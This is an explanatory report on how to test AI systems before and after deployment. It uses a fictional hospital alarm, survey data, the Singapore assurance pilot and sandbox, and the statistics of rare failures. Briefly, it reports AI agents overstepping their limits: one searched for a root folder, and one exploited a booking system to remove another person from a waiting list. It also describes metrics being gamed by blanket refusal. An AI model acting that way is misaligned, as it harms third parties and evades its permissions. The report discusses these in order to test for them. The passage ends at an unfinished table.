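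Other controls reintroduced the problem they were meant to solve. Many developers checked their agent's work with a second AI model, and 17 worried that controls were themselves inconsistent. A checker that sometimes approves a wrong answer may still be better than none, but the team has to test it too, and ten of these developers had already said they lacked good ways to test.

The hospital can keep the nurses' rounds as a control without making the alarm less useful. But rounds take staff time, and the hospital is tempted to cut them because the alarm seems to make them unnecessary.

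It is uncertain how far the IBM findings apply elsewhere. All 35 interviewees worked for one company, which had an AI ethics board and its own governance software. Lee and colleagues chose people who had already dealt with the risks of agents, so they were probably more aware of them than most developers are. The three researchers who coded the interviews also worked for IBM at the time, although they discussed the themes with colleagues outside the company. The interviews are better evidence of how the barriers work than of how common they are, because the counts show only how many people raised a subject. For example, 22 of the 35 brought up engineering cost, but this does not mean that 63% of developers face it, and the other 13 interviewees may well face it too.

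### Which hospitals test their models

*New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) summarises an analysis by Paige Nong and colleagues of a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, most often to forecast how inpatients would fare, as the fictional alarm does. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias.

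Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that the share of hospitals evaluating all or most of their models rose between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. (Their 2023 figure for accuracy differs slightly from McDill's.) Including hospitals that evaluated only a few of their models raises the 2024 figures to 82% and 74%, so how careful hospitals appear depends on which figures are reported.

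The surveyed hospitals reported whether they had done an evaluation on their own patients, but not how thorough it was, so a hospital that tested its alarm on 10,000 admissions and one that looked at 50 could both answer yes.

Ability explains a good part of why some hospitals evaluate their own predictive AI models and others don't. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that the hospitals that did so were more often those that had built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system. A hospital that can build a model already employs people who can test one. Small and rural hospitals have the least capacity to test models locally, although they would learn the most from doing so. Nong worries about them because they buy models off the shelf that may have been designed for very different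 patients.

Money can affect motivation too, so the pattern doesn't prove that skills are the obstacle. *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, lists several reasons Nong's team suggested for why hospitals skip evaluation. One is underestimating the harm, which is a failure of awareness. Cost, having no financial incentive and believing that nobody requires an evaluation weaken motivation, while a lack of technical capacity limits ability. The survey did not ask hospitals for their reasons, though.

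The "don't know" answers point more directly to a lack of awareness. In 2024, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" when asked whether they evaluated their models for accuracy, and 21% gave that answer about bias. Since 82% had evaluated at least some models for accuracy and 74% for bias, hardly any seem to have answered that they had evaluated none. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology, usually the chief information officer. If that person does not know whether anyone has checked a model for bias, it is unclear whether anyone else at the hospital does.

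Hospitals have adopted generative AI faster than researchers have measured how they evaluate it. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Most of them used it to write notes from recordings of conversations with patients. The evaluation figures are from 2024 and cover only predictive models, so they don't show whether hospitals evaluate these newer systems.

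### Independent challenge

Hospitals often divide responsibility for evaluating AI, which may help explain a "don't know" answer. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals held more than one person or group accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and about a quarter held four accountable. Two-thirds had a special committee, and 60% named department heads as accountable.

Sharing responsibility for evaluation can make it safer, because one group may catch what another has missed. It can also create what Saeri and colleagues describe as an accountability sink, in which nobody takes responsibility because everyone shares it. In the fictional hospital, the AI committee might assume that the head of the ward has checked the results by group, while the head of the ward assumes that the IT department has, and the IT department assumes that the provider did before selling the alarm. Each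 of them could truthfully answer in a survey that several groups were accountable.

Banks try to avoid this by giving each group a different job, an arrangement known as the three lines of defence. The people who run the business and use the model are the first line, the risk management team is the second, and internal auditors are the third. The second line mainly provides independent challenge, a critical review by experts who did not build the system and have the standing to change or stop it.

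Each part of that definition excludes something that can pass for a review. The provider's chief engineer knows the alarm better than anyone, but built it and wants to sell it. A committee of senior doctors may have the power to stop the launch, but if none of them can tell whether 100 cases of deterioration are enough to judge the alarm's performance in group B, they can only ask whether the provider is happy with the result. An outside statistician could tell them whether 100 cases are enough, but if the report arrives after the hospital has signed the contract and nobody has to respond to it, it is advice rather than a challenge. Catching the agent that searched for the root folder is an example of a real challenge, since it took a cybersecurity team to do it.

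Independent challenge can go wrong when reviewers lack the skills to examine a system properly. They may approve it because its builders sound confident, or they may refuse to approve anything they can't examine. The hospital's patients are worse off if reviewers approve a bad alarm or hold up a good one.

Financial firms report more of the second problem. In late 2025, the Bank of England held three roundtables, one with smaller banks and larger UK-focused banks, one with big global banks and one with insurers. According to its February 2026 summary, second-line risk teams were still cautious about AI, which could delay its introduction. This was partly because few people had the necessary skills, while the technology was complex, changed quickly and had many uses, and partly because firms wanted to be able to show comprehensively that they met their supervisors' expectations.

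Participants disagreed about whether this caution was excessive or unavoidable. The Bank did not publish who took each side or how many did, and the participants worked for firms that want to use AI and answer to the supervisor hosting the meeting. They did not simply blame the rules, though. Several praised the UK's supervisory statement on model risk as pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

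Reviews of AI systems can be delayed by a shortage of qualified reviewers or by unnecessary paperwork, and the two call for different judgements. Suppose a hospital's AI alarm waits five months for the only qualified reviewer, who then spends a month testing it on the hospital's own records. Only the testing makes patients safer, so a second reviewer would let the hospital move faster without taking more risk. If the six months instead go into documents that nobody uses to make decisions, more reviewers will only produce more documents. The length of a review is therefore a bad measure of whether it is too cautious. It is better to measure how often reviews find something that changes the system or the decision.

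Delay also harms patients, since those whom the alarm would have caught go unnoticed in the meantime. But people who want to skip the review because the system will save lives are assuming something that the hospital's test on old records did not show.

US hospitals offer a rough idea of how much delay goes with careful checking. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the 2024 survey to compare hospitals by whether they consistently did three things with their predictive models: evaluate accuracy, evaluate bias, and monitor the models after introducing them. Of the hospitals that did all three, 40% already used generative AI and another 40% planned to start within a year. Of those that did only one, 61% already used it. Hospitals that did none were the slowest, with 28% already using it, probably because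 many are small and short of money. These are simple comparisons between different kinds of hospital, so they don't show that checking caused the delay.

Banks have traditionally validated a model by working out how its inputs lead to its outputs. Several participants in the Bank's roundtables said that this was no longer workable for the most complex models and could not continue in its current form as generative AI and agents spread. They wanted risk teams to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. London gave much the same answer for medicine.

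However, a risk team that stops trying to interpret the model has to examine the test more closely, starting with which people it covered and whether they were treated as people will be once staff act on the system's output. A test on past records, for example, would have missed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data.

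## The test strategy: from possible harms to tests and pass marks

A test strategy is a plan that sets out which harms to test for, how to test for them, what data and pass marks to use, and who decides. An acceptance criterion is a pass mark that the organisation sets before it runs the test. Without one, a hospital can learn that its alarm catches 79% of the patients who deteriorate and still have no agreement on whether 79% is enough.

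An organisation can build a strategy in eight steps:

1. State what the system is for and where that use ends.
2. List the harms it could cause.
3. Turn each harm into a quality attribute, a measure and an acceptance criterion.
4. Choose the test data and the method.
5. Decide how deeply to test, according to the risk.
6. Name the testers and the person who decides.
7. Record the results.
8. Define which changes trigger a new test.

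Three public frameworks approach test strategy differently. The UK framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, starts from 21 quality attributes, such as safety, explainability and usability, and shows at which stage of a project to test each one. ISO/IEC's technical specification starts from the system's risks. The Australian Government's technical standard is a set of numbered criteria that its agencies either "must" or "should" meet.

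They also differ in how strictly they require particular tests. Under the Australian Government's *Statement 28*, agencies must feed the system harmful or incorrect inputs and run it under extreme conditions, but adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately attack the system, is only recommended. In the UK framework, the amount of adversarial testing depends on the risk, and ISO/IEC covers it in a separate document of the same series. The Australian requirements are stricter on independence. *Statement 26* requires "a degree of independence" between testers and developers, while the UK framework lists outside assessors only "where applicable".

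Both governments let each organisation set its own pass marks. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), does the same, because a system that helps diagnose patients needs to be more accurate than one that answers customers' questions. So an organisation can follow any of these documents closely and still choose a pass mark that is too low.

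### Intended use and possible harms

The hospital can state the alarm's intended use in one sentence: it prompts a nurse to examine an adult on a general ward who may be about to get dangerously worse. The test data therefore excludes records from children and from intensive care, where staff watch patients constantly. Since the alarm only prompts a nurse, the test has to cover how nurses respond as well as the alarm's score.

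The hospital should also decide when the alarm should give no score. The Australian Government requires its agencies to make the same kind of decision about their own systems. For example, the alarm should give no score if nobody has measured a patient's pulse and blood pressure since the day before. A low score would look reassuring, but it would only mean that the alarm had no recent measurements.

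The next step is to list the possible harms. In 2025, Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot had outside specialists test 17 systems that used generative AI. The pilot's main report, AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, describes two ways participants decided what to test. Some started from a long catalogue of AI risks and rated each one for their own use. Others started by asking what mattered most to the organisation and the people affected, without looking at regulations. The second way is often faster, but the organisation may have to justify its choices afterwards.

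The hospital has a reason to both ask its staff and use a catalogue. The staff will mention false alarms but may not think of missed patients, and they are even less likely to bring up a difference between groups. A catalogue would include those last two risks, along with dozens that have nothing to do with a ward alarm. The staff could strike out the irrelevant ones in an afternoon.

The pilot's participants listed very different harms, even though all their systems relied on similar models. According to the AI Verify Foundation, Standard Chartered, a bank, worried that its system would break the rules on investment advice in the emails it drafted to wealthy clients. CheckMate, which runs an online fact-checker, worried that attackers would get its system to label fraudulent messages as authentic. Changi General Hospital in Singapore used its system to summarise medical reports and recommend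 follow-up examinations, and worried about wrong facts and wrong recommendations. The participants would have learned little about these harms by testing the model alone.

### Measures and pass marks

For each harm, the hospital picks the quality attribute that would keep the harm rare, a measure of that attribute, and the lowest acceptable value. For example, if the harm is that a patient deteriorates without an alarm, the attribute is accuracy, the measure is sensitivity, and the criterion is at least 75%.

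A measure can have the right name and still measure the wrong thing. Testers of language models often use a measure called faithfulness, which compares a system's answer with its source documents. The AI Verify Foundation warns that some versions check whether the source supports the answer, and others only whether the source contradicts it. If a summary says that a patient has no allergies but the source doesn't mention allergies, the summary fails the first check and passes the second.

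Averages cause a similar problem. Suppose a system summarises the report of a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, and gets nine facts right but the number of polyps wrong. If the measure weights every fact equally, the system scores 90%, even though the number of polyps may determine when the patient has to come back. The remedy is to have a doctor approve the measure as well as the results.

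IMDA describes two ways to choose the pass mark. For severe or irreversible harms, it suggests hard gates, which allow no failures in the test. A chatbot that gives harmful answers about self-harm even once in the test should not go live. For other harms, an organisation can require the system to do at least as well as, for example, the people who do the work now, a competing product or the system's previous version.

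Organisations can combine an overall pass mark with a stricter rule for high-stakes questions. Litmus, a service that tests chatbots for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 test prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe answers, so a chatbot tested on the full set could pass with 80 unsafe answers. But a single failure on a high-stakes question, such as one where the answer could mislead citizens, requires an investigation whatever the overall score.

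A hard gate would not work for missed patients, because an alarm can be certain to miss none only if it rings for every patient. It makes more sense to compare the alarm with the scoring chart that nurses already use. The hospital can run the chart on the same records and set the alarm's pass mark at least as high as the chart's result.

An organisation has to set the pass marks before it sees the results because people adjust their standards to what they find. A hospital that already knew its alarm caught 80% of the patients in group A and 70% in group B could decide that a ten-point gap was acceptable, and nobody could prove that it had earlier considered such a gap too large. IMDA gives the same reason for setting thresholds before testing, but allows an organisation to lower them afterwards with proper justification, for example if it has added a safeguard that makes errors less harmful.

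This exception is reasonable but easy to abuse, since a team three weeks from launch can usually find a justification. The hospital can limit abuse by requiring a written reason and approval from someone outside the project.

### The hospital's five criteria

The hospital agrees on the following criteria before it runs the alarm on the 10,000 past admissions.

| Possible harm | Quality attribute | Acceptance criterion | Test |
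|---|---|---|---|
| A patient deteriorates and the alarm stays silent | Accuracy | Overall sensitivity of at least 75% | Run the alarm on past admissions |
| The alarm misses more patients in one group than in the other | Fairness | A gap in sensitivity between groups A and B of at most 5 percentage points | Count the same results by group |
| Blood results arrive late and the alarm misses patients it would otherwise catch | Robustness | Sensitivity of at least 70% when blood results arrive late | Run the same admissions with the blood results delayed |
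| A nurse cannot tell why the alarm rang and checks the wrong thing | Transparency | Nurses can say what an alarm relied on in 9 of 10 cases | Show nurses real alarms and ask them |
| The alarm rings and nobody acts in time | Human oversight | Nurses and alarm together catch at least 70% of the patients who deteriorate | Have nurses work through realistic cases with the alarm |

The groups need a criterion of their own because group A dominates the overall figure. Of the 900 patients who deteriorated, 800 were in group A. An alarm that detected 680 of those 800 and nobody in group B would have an overall sensitivity of 76%. It would meet the first criterion but be useless to a fifth of the hospital's patients.

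The pass mark for late blood results is lower than the overall pass mark because the alarm has less information when results are late. The hospital accepts some loss of performance, but the alarm must still work when the laboratory is busy.

The pass mark for nurses and alarm together is also lower than the mark for the alarm alone, because the first test counts a catch as soon as the alarm rings, while this one also requires a nurse to respond in time. Nurses will notice some patients without the alarm and will respond late to some alerts, and only a test with nurses shows which effect is larger.

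### When nobody knows the right answer

Most of these criteria assume that someone can tell right outputs from wrong ones. The difficulty of doing this is called the oracle problem, and each of the four usual workarounds solves only part of it.

The hospital can ask experts for labels. Two doctors could read a patient's notes and decide whether an alarm at that moment would have been justified. They could then credit the alarm for a patient whom a nurse happened to visit and treat in time. They should not see the alarm's score first, since it might sway them. Doctors don't have time to read the notes of 10,000 patients, and when they disagree about a patient, the test has no right answer for that patient either.

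Many testers therefore use a second AI model for grading. The AI Verify Foundation found that testers used a language model as a judge in 14 of the pilot's 17 cases and human reviewers in 13, often to check the automated grades. The model can also be wrong, so testers have to compare a sample of its grades with experts' grades before they trust the rest.

Later outcomes are much cheaper, because the hospital already has them, and they are less open to dispute than an opinion. Their weakness is that people may have acted in the meantime, as the nurse did in that example. Banks have a harder version of this problem. A bank finds out whether the customers it lent to repaid their loans, but never whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so its records won't show when a credit model wrongly rejects good applicants.

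The hospital can start comparing the alarm with current practice without any labels. It runs the alarm and the nurses' existing chart on the same records and looks at the patients on whom they disagree. If they disagree about 400 patients, doctors read 400 sets of notes instead of 10,000. But this method does not reveal patients whom both the alarm and the chart missed.

The remaining way, called metamorphic testing, is to test relations that must hold between outputs. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, and checks for that effect without needing to know the right output in either case. In the UK framework's example, making a medical image 5% brighter should not radically change the diagnosis. For the alarm, changing the bed number should not change the score. Nor should reporting a laboratory result in different units, if the software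 converts it correctly. Submitting one pneumonia patient's record with and without asthma, to find the flaw in the pneumonia model, is also a metamorphic test.

A tester can run thousands of metamorphic tests overnight. They can prove that something is wrong, but passing them proves little. A broken alarm that gave every patient the same score would pass every test that requires the score to stay the same.

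Sometimes part of a task follows a rule, and testers can check the system against it. At Changi General Hospital, the system read medical reports and recommended when patients should return for a check. Besides comparing its recommendations with a doctor's, the testing firm, SoftServe, added two tests, which the AI Verify Foundation describes. The first compared the facts the model extracted from a report with the facts a doctor had found in it. The second put the extracted facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline, which always gives the same recommendation for the same facts, and compared the result with the system's recommendation. If a recommendation was wrong, the testers could see whether the model had misread the report or misapplied the guideline. Both added tests ran as ordinary scripts, so they didn't need an AI judge.

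### Data, depth and responsibility

The test data must be separate from the data that trained the model, as *Statement 26* requires, because a model can do well on records it has memorised. A hospital that buys an alarm and tests it on its own records usually meets this requirement, but it should ask the provider whether the model was trained on records from the same hospital.

Separate data may still be unsuitable. Thirteen of the 17 participants in the pilot called finding the right test data a major challenge. Changi General Hospital had many old patient records, but experts had to annotate them again before an automated test could use them. Public test sets helped little with most risks. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), the testers of a Singaporean health chatbot found fixed or universal test sets inadequate for a system used in such a specific context.

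If real records do not contain the difficult cases, testers can create them. Resaro, a testing firm, added errors and missing values to 100 ordinary queries for an assistant that helps banks detect money laundering. The hospital does something similar when it delays the blood results in its records. This is better than waiting for real delays because the same patients are tested with and without the delay, so any difference in performance comes from the delay.

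There is always more that could be tested, so the strategy has to specify how thorough testing should be. The UK framework bases this on risk, which depends on factors such as safety, people's legal rights, the number of people affected and how new the technology is. A tool that corrects typing errors needs only light checks, while a system that could endanger lives needs exhaustive ones, possibly including an external audit.

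IMDA distinguishes breadth, the range of situations tested, from depth, how thoroughly each situation is tested, which includes repeating the same input. If repeating everything costs too much, it suggests running the full set once and repeating only selected cases, such as those where the output was close to unsafe. That is good advice for a language model, but repetition would add nothing for the hospital's alarm, which always gives the same output for the same input. The hospital should focus on breadth by testing nights and weekends, surgical wards, and patients with missing readings.

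Next, the strategy names who will run the tests and who will decide whether to go ahead. To get an independent check, the hospital asks a statistician from outside the project to run the tests on past records and a senior nurse to organise the tests with staff. They recommend going ahead, going ahead with conditions or doing more work, and the medical director decides. The UK framework also separates the testers' recommendation from the decision.

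Someone else should check the test itself. Under the Australian Government's *Statement 27*, a person must verify that the test design is correct, consistent and complete. Mistakes in a test are easy to make and hard to spot in the results. For example, if the statistician's script counted alarms that rang after a patient had collapsed, the measured sensitivity would be too high.

The test record should be detailed enough for someone who wasn't involved to repeat the test. It should include the alarm's version and threshold, the dates of the admissions, and the result for every criterion, including those the alarm failed. If the hospital goes ahead despite a failure, it should record who accepted the failure and why. The UK framework includes this requirement for fairness, where someone must consciously sign off any remaining disparity and give a reason.

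Finally, the strategy lists the changes that make the test results out of date. The obvious one is a new version of the model. Others include new laboratory equipment, a move to a ward with different patients, and cuts to the nurses' rounds. The hospital should also set a date for a new test in case it overlooks a change. A hospital that uses the alarm as an online service may not notice when the provider updates the alarm, so the contract should require notice of every update.

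### The Singapore pilot and its successor

The Singapore pilot produced a detailed public account of organisations attempting these steps. IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the pilot in February 2025 and published the findings that May. They paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the United States.

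Two of the AI Verify Foundation's ground rules matter most for a test strategy. Participants had to test the application (the whole AI system), not just the model underneath it, because most existing work on AI testing looked only at models. The tester also had to be a different organisation from the one that had built or deployed the system.

The participants found it harder to decide what to test and how to interpret the results than to run the tests, partly because many of the tasks had never been automated, so nobody had settled what counted as a good result. Context made a large difference, since a hospital tolerates fewer errors than a help desk. Testers rarely used ready-made test sets for language models, except to check public-facing systems for offensive or dangerous content.

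Participants needed human experts at every stage, from choosing the risks and measures to labelling data, checking the automated judges and interpreting the results. The AI Verify Foundation observes that people widely accepted this in theory but underestimated how much of the experts' time it would take. Its *CGH x Softserve* (2025) lists getting continued help from busy experts among the difficulties at Changi General Hospital. It also suggests having the system cite the passage behind each fact it extracts, so that a doctor can check the fact without rereading the whole report.

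Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Testing on this modest scale may ease hospitals' worries about cost, but it is less reassuring for patients who want to know how thorough the testing was.

There are other reasons for caution. Of the 17 systems, 16 were already live, though seven of those were trial versions or open only to a limited group, so the lessons about testing before deployment come mostly from systems people were already using. The organisers also wanted to build a market for AI testing, and the testing firms wanted customers. The pilot shows how testers worked, but without a comparison group it can't show whether their work prevented any harm.

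It is also unclear whether another firm would have reached the same conclusions. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants asked for standards that would lead two testers to the same outcome for the same system, which suggests that they can't yet rely on testers to agree.

The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025 and has no end date. According to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each test lasts up to three months and leads to a published case study, but not to regulatory approval. AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reports that 30 systems from 14 sectors had been tested by May 2026. That total seems to include the pilot, since the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026. Changi General Hospital took part again, this time with a chatbot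 that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis, treatment and doses.

Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the results for these systems stay confidential between deployer and tester, and participants publish only their methods and difficulties. Confidentiality probably persuades more companies to take part, but it prevents a hospital considering a similar chatbot from learning whether the tested one passed, even though the hospital can copy the test.

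The sandbox's main public product so far is therefore guidance. In October 2026, IMDA released a starter kit for testing AI agents, which draws on work in the sandbox. *No single safeguard is sufficient* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that testers using the kit should examine an agent's actions throughout a task as well as the final output. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes a recent incident in which somebody in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only for a booking would miss this, so the kit also covers which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions.

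On the same day, IMDA announced the first five testing firms accredited under a new programme. Accreditation lasts a year and covers particular kinds of testing, so a firm accredited to attack chatbots may not be accredited for anything else. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that a test by an accredited firm covers an agreed list of risks at one point in time, that it does not cover later changes to the system, and that the deployer is still responsible for any remaining risk.

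### Do fixed criteria invite box-ticking?

One objection is that pass marks change what people try to achieve. The hospital's project team was supposed to produce a safe alarm, but once the five criteria were written, its task became meeting them, which may be easier. Harms missing from the list get no attention, and once every criterion is met, anyone who still has doubts looks obstructive.

The hospital's own criteria carry this danger. None of them limits false alarms, so an alarm that rang for every patient would pass the first three, because its sensitivity would be 100% in both groups, with or without the blood results. The transparency criterion has a similar weakness. If most alarms depend on blood pressure, nurses could answer "blood pressure" every time and be right in nine cases out of ten without understanding why the alarm rang.

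Testing the nurses and the alarm together offers some protection, because nurses who receive an alert for every patient will soon stop responding. But the test must last long enough for them to lose patience. A better protection is to pair each measure with another that gets worse when someone games the first. A chatbot can avoid every unsafe answer by refusing to answer at all, so the testers of Changi Airport's chatbot also measured false refusals, which are refusals of questions it was supposed to answer. The hospital would be wise to add an equivalent measure for the alarm, either a minimum precision or a limit on alerts per shift.

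Abandoning fixed criteria would not solve the problem, because the team would still be under pressure to launch and could then choose its standards after seeing the results. Even the UK framework, which Boban describes as "not a checklist or a rigid standard", calls for written target values at the planning stage and a completed checklist at deployment. In practice, it is closer to the Australian list of requirements than that description suggests.

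The objection is strongest against organisations that treat a pass as permission. If the alarm fails a criterion, the hospital should have to fix it or explain in writing why it is going ahead. The medical director should still be free to refuse an alarm that passes all five, because of a problem nobody thought to list. Testers need some time to look for such problems without a pass mark, for example a day spent trying to make the alarm fail in ways the five criteria do not cover. Whatever they find can become a criterion in the next test.

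## Sufficient evidence: what a test result shows and how many cases it takes

The hospital's test found that the alarm caught 70% of the group B patients who deteriorated. This figure comes from only 100 patients, so chance may have distorted it, and another year's records might have given 64% or 76%. The test may also have measured the wrong thing, for example by counting alarms that rang after a doctor had started treatment. Testers call a test valid if it measures what matters for the decision. Testing more patients reduces the effect of chance but does not make an invalid test valid, so it can leave the hospital more confident in a wrong answer.

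### How far chance can shift a result

Testers express the effect of chance as a 95% confidence interval. For a share p measured on n independent cases, the usual formula is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the hospital repeated its test on many fresh samples of similar patients and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. In group A, the alarm caught 640 of 800 patients, so p is 0.80, the margin is just under 3 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 77% to 83%. In group B, it caught 70 of 100, so the margin is 9 points and the interval runs from about 61% to 79%.

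For sensitivity, n counts only the patients who deteriorated. Group B had 2,000 admissions, but only 100 of those patients deteriorated, and the 1,900 who stayed stable can't be used to measure how many cases the alarm misses. If the hospital wants a margin of 5 points in group B, solving the formula for n gives 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05², or about 323 patients who deteriorated. Since 5% of group B patients deteriorate, the hospital would need about 6,500 admissions from group B. Group B makes up a fifth of all admissions, so that means more than 32,000 records in total. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases, because n is under a square root in the formula.

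Real tests face the same shortage. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. The study covered 31,951 hospital stays. Patients under 34 accounted for 7,647 of them, but sepsis occurred in only 54 of those. The model caught 35% of the 54, and the formula gives an interval from 22% to 48%. A hospital could not use so wide an interval to predict how many young patients the model will miss, but the whole interval is below the 62% the model catches overall, which is enough to show that it catches a smaller share of cases in young patients. The number of cases needed therefore depends on what the hospital wants to know.

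The hospital also has to decide whether a pass mark applies to the measured figure or to the lower end of the interval. Overall, the alarm caught 79% of the patients who deteriorated, with an interval from 76% to 82%, so it clears the 75% mark either way. For group B, the interval includes values on both sides of 75%, so the result would not establish whether the alarm meets a separate 75% mark for that group. The gap between the groups is even less certain, because chance affects both figures. An alarm can pass a small test by luck if only the measured figure counts, but if the lower end counts, a good alarm can fail because the hospital tested too few patients. For a harm as serious as a missed patient, using the lower end is better, as long as the hospital works out beforehand how many cases it needs, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did for their own study in *Performance of a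 Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. The sepsis model produces a new score for each patient every 15 minutes, so a two-day stay yields 192 scores, but these all come from one patient and are correlated. Treating them as 192 cases would make the interval far too narrow. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by calculating their intervals from random samples of whole hospital stays. Similarly, putting the same question to a language model ten times shows how consistent its answers are, but still tests it on only one question.

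### When a test finds no failures

The formula doesn't work when a test finds no failures. If a chatbot gives 20 safe answers out of 20, p is 1 and the margin is zero, which wrongly implies that 20 answers are enough to prove the chatbot is always safe.

A better method is to ask how high the failure rate could be without making a clean test very unlikely. If each case fails with probability p, the chance that n independent cases all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester finds the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

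(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n cases can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The Singapore pilot's testers typically used a few hundred cases, and 300 without a failure put the rate below about 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the tester needs about 47,000 cases in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim.

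Passing even a hard gate is therefore limited evidence of safety. A chatbot that answers all 1,600 of Litmus's test prompts safely could still fail about once in every 530 similar prompts. If people asked it 10,000 such questions a day, up to 19 might get an unsafe answer. The real number would probably be lower, because most people ask easier questions than testers do. But the 1-in-530 bound applies only to the mix of questions in the test, and the chatbot could fail every time on a kind of question the testers left out.

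### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers who design aircraft controls want failure rates far below 1 in 10,000. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to demonstrate such rates. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for about ten billion hours between failures, so testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see the first. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait an average of 114 years, and they can rarely afford more than ten copies.

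Butler and Finelli also examined whether testers could predict the failure rate from progress in fixing bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Alternatively, several teams can write the same program separately, and the system can use the output that most versions agree on. This gives the required reliability only if the versions fail independently, which no feasible experiment can confirm at such low rates.

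Butler and Finelli point out an exception to this argument. Flight controls process ten or more inputs per second, so they have very many chances to fail. A system that receives one input a day has far fewer, and if testers could check each input in a tenth of a second, the same demonstration would take about 16 months. The hospital's alarm is closer to the second kind, because it scores each patient once an hour and a computer can run through years of records overnight. However, somebody has to know whether each output was right, and no hospital has billions of labelled records.

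A more practical reply is that most AI systems fail far more often than this. The alarm misses 21% of the patients who deteriorate, and 900 cases are enough to measure that well. The limit matters for rare and catastrophic failures, such as an AI agent ordering a fatal dose. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Even so, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, highly recommends statistical testing at the most demanding safety level, while recognising how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

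For the fatal dose, the hospital would do better to prevent the failure than to try to measure how rare it is. A conventional program can block every order above a fixed maximum, and testers can check that rule directly. Adding a second imperfect safeguard helps less than multiplying the miss rates suggests. If the alarm misses one patient in five and the nurses' rounds miss one in ten, together they miss one in fifty only if they fail independently. Both may well miss a patient whose pulse and blood pressure look normal.

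### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such models by the AUROC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

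*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Chance can't explain the disagreement with Epic, because the margin of error on the model's sensitivity is less than two percentage points with 2,552 cases.

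Part of the explanation is how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that Epic used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. These are proxy labels, meaning records that stand in for what the tester wants to know. Billing habits differ between hospitals. The time of treatment is a good proxy for the onset of sepsis only if clinicians never notice it late, but the model is needed because they sometimes do.

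The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input, which can cause leakage. Leakage occurs when a test gives the model information that it would not have when a prediction would be useful. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the patient's score rises, and the test counts the higher score as a successful prediction even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect on 77,582 hospital stays by changing which of the model's predictions they counted.

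| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
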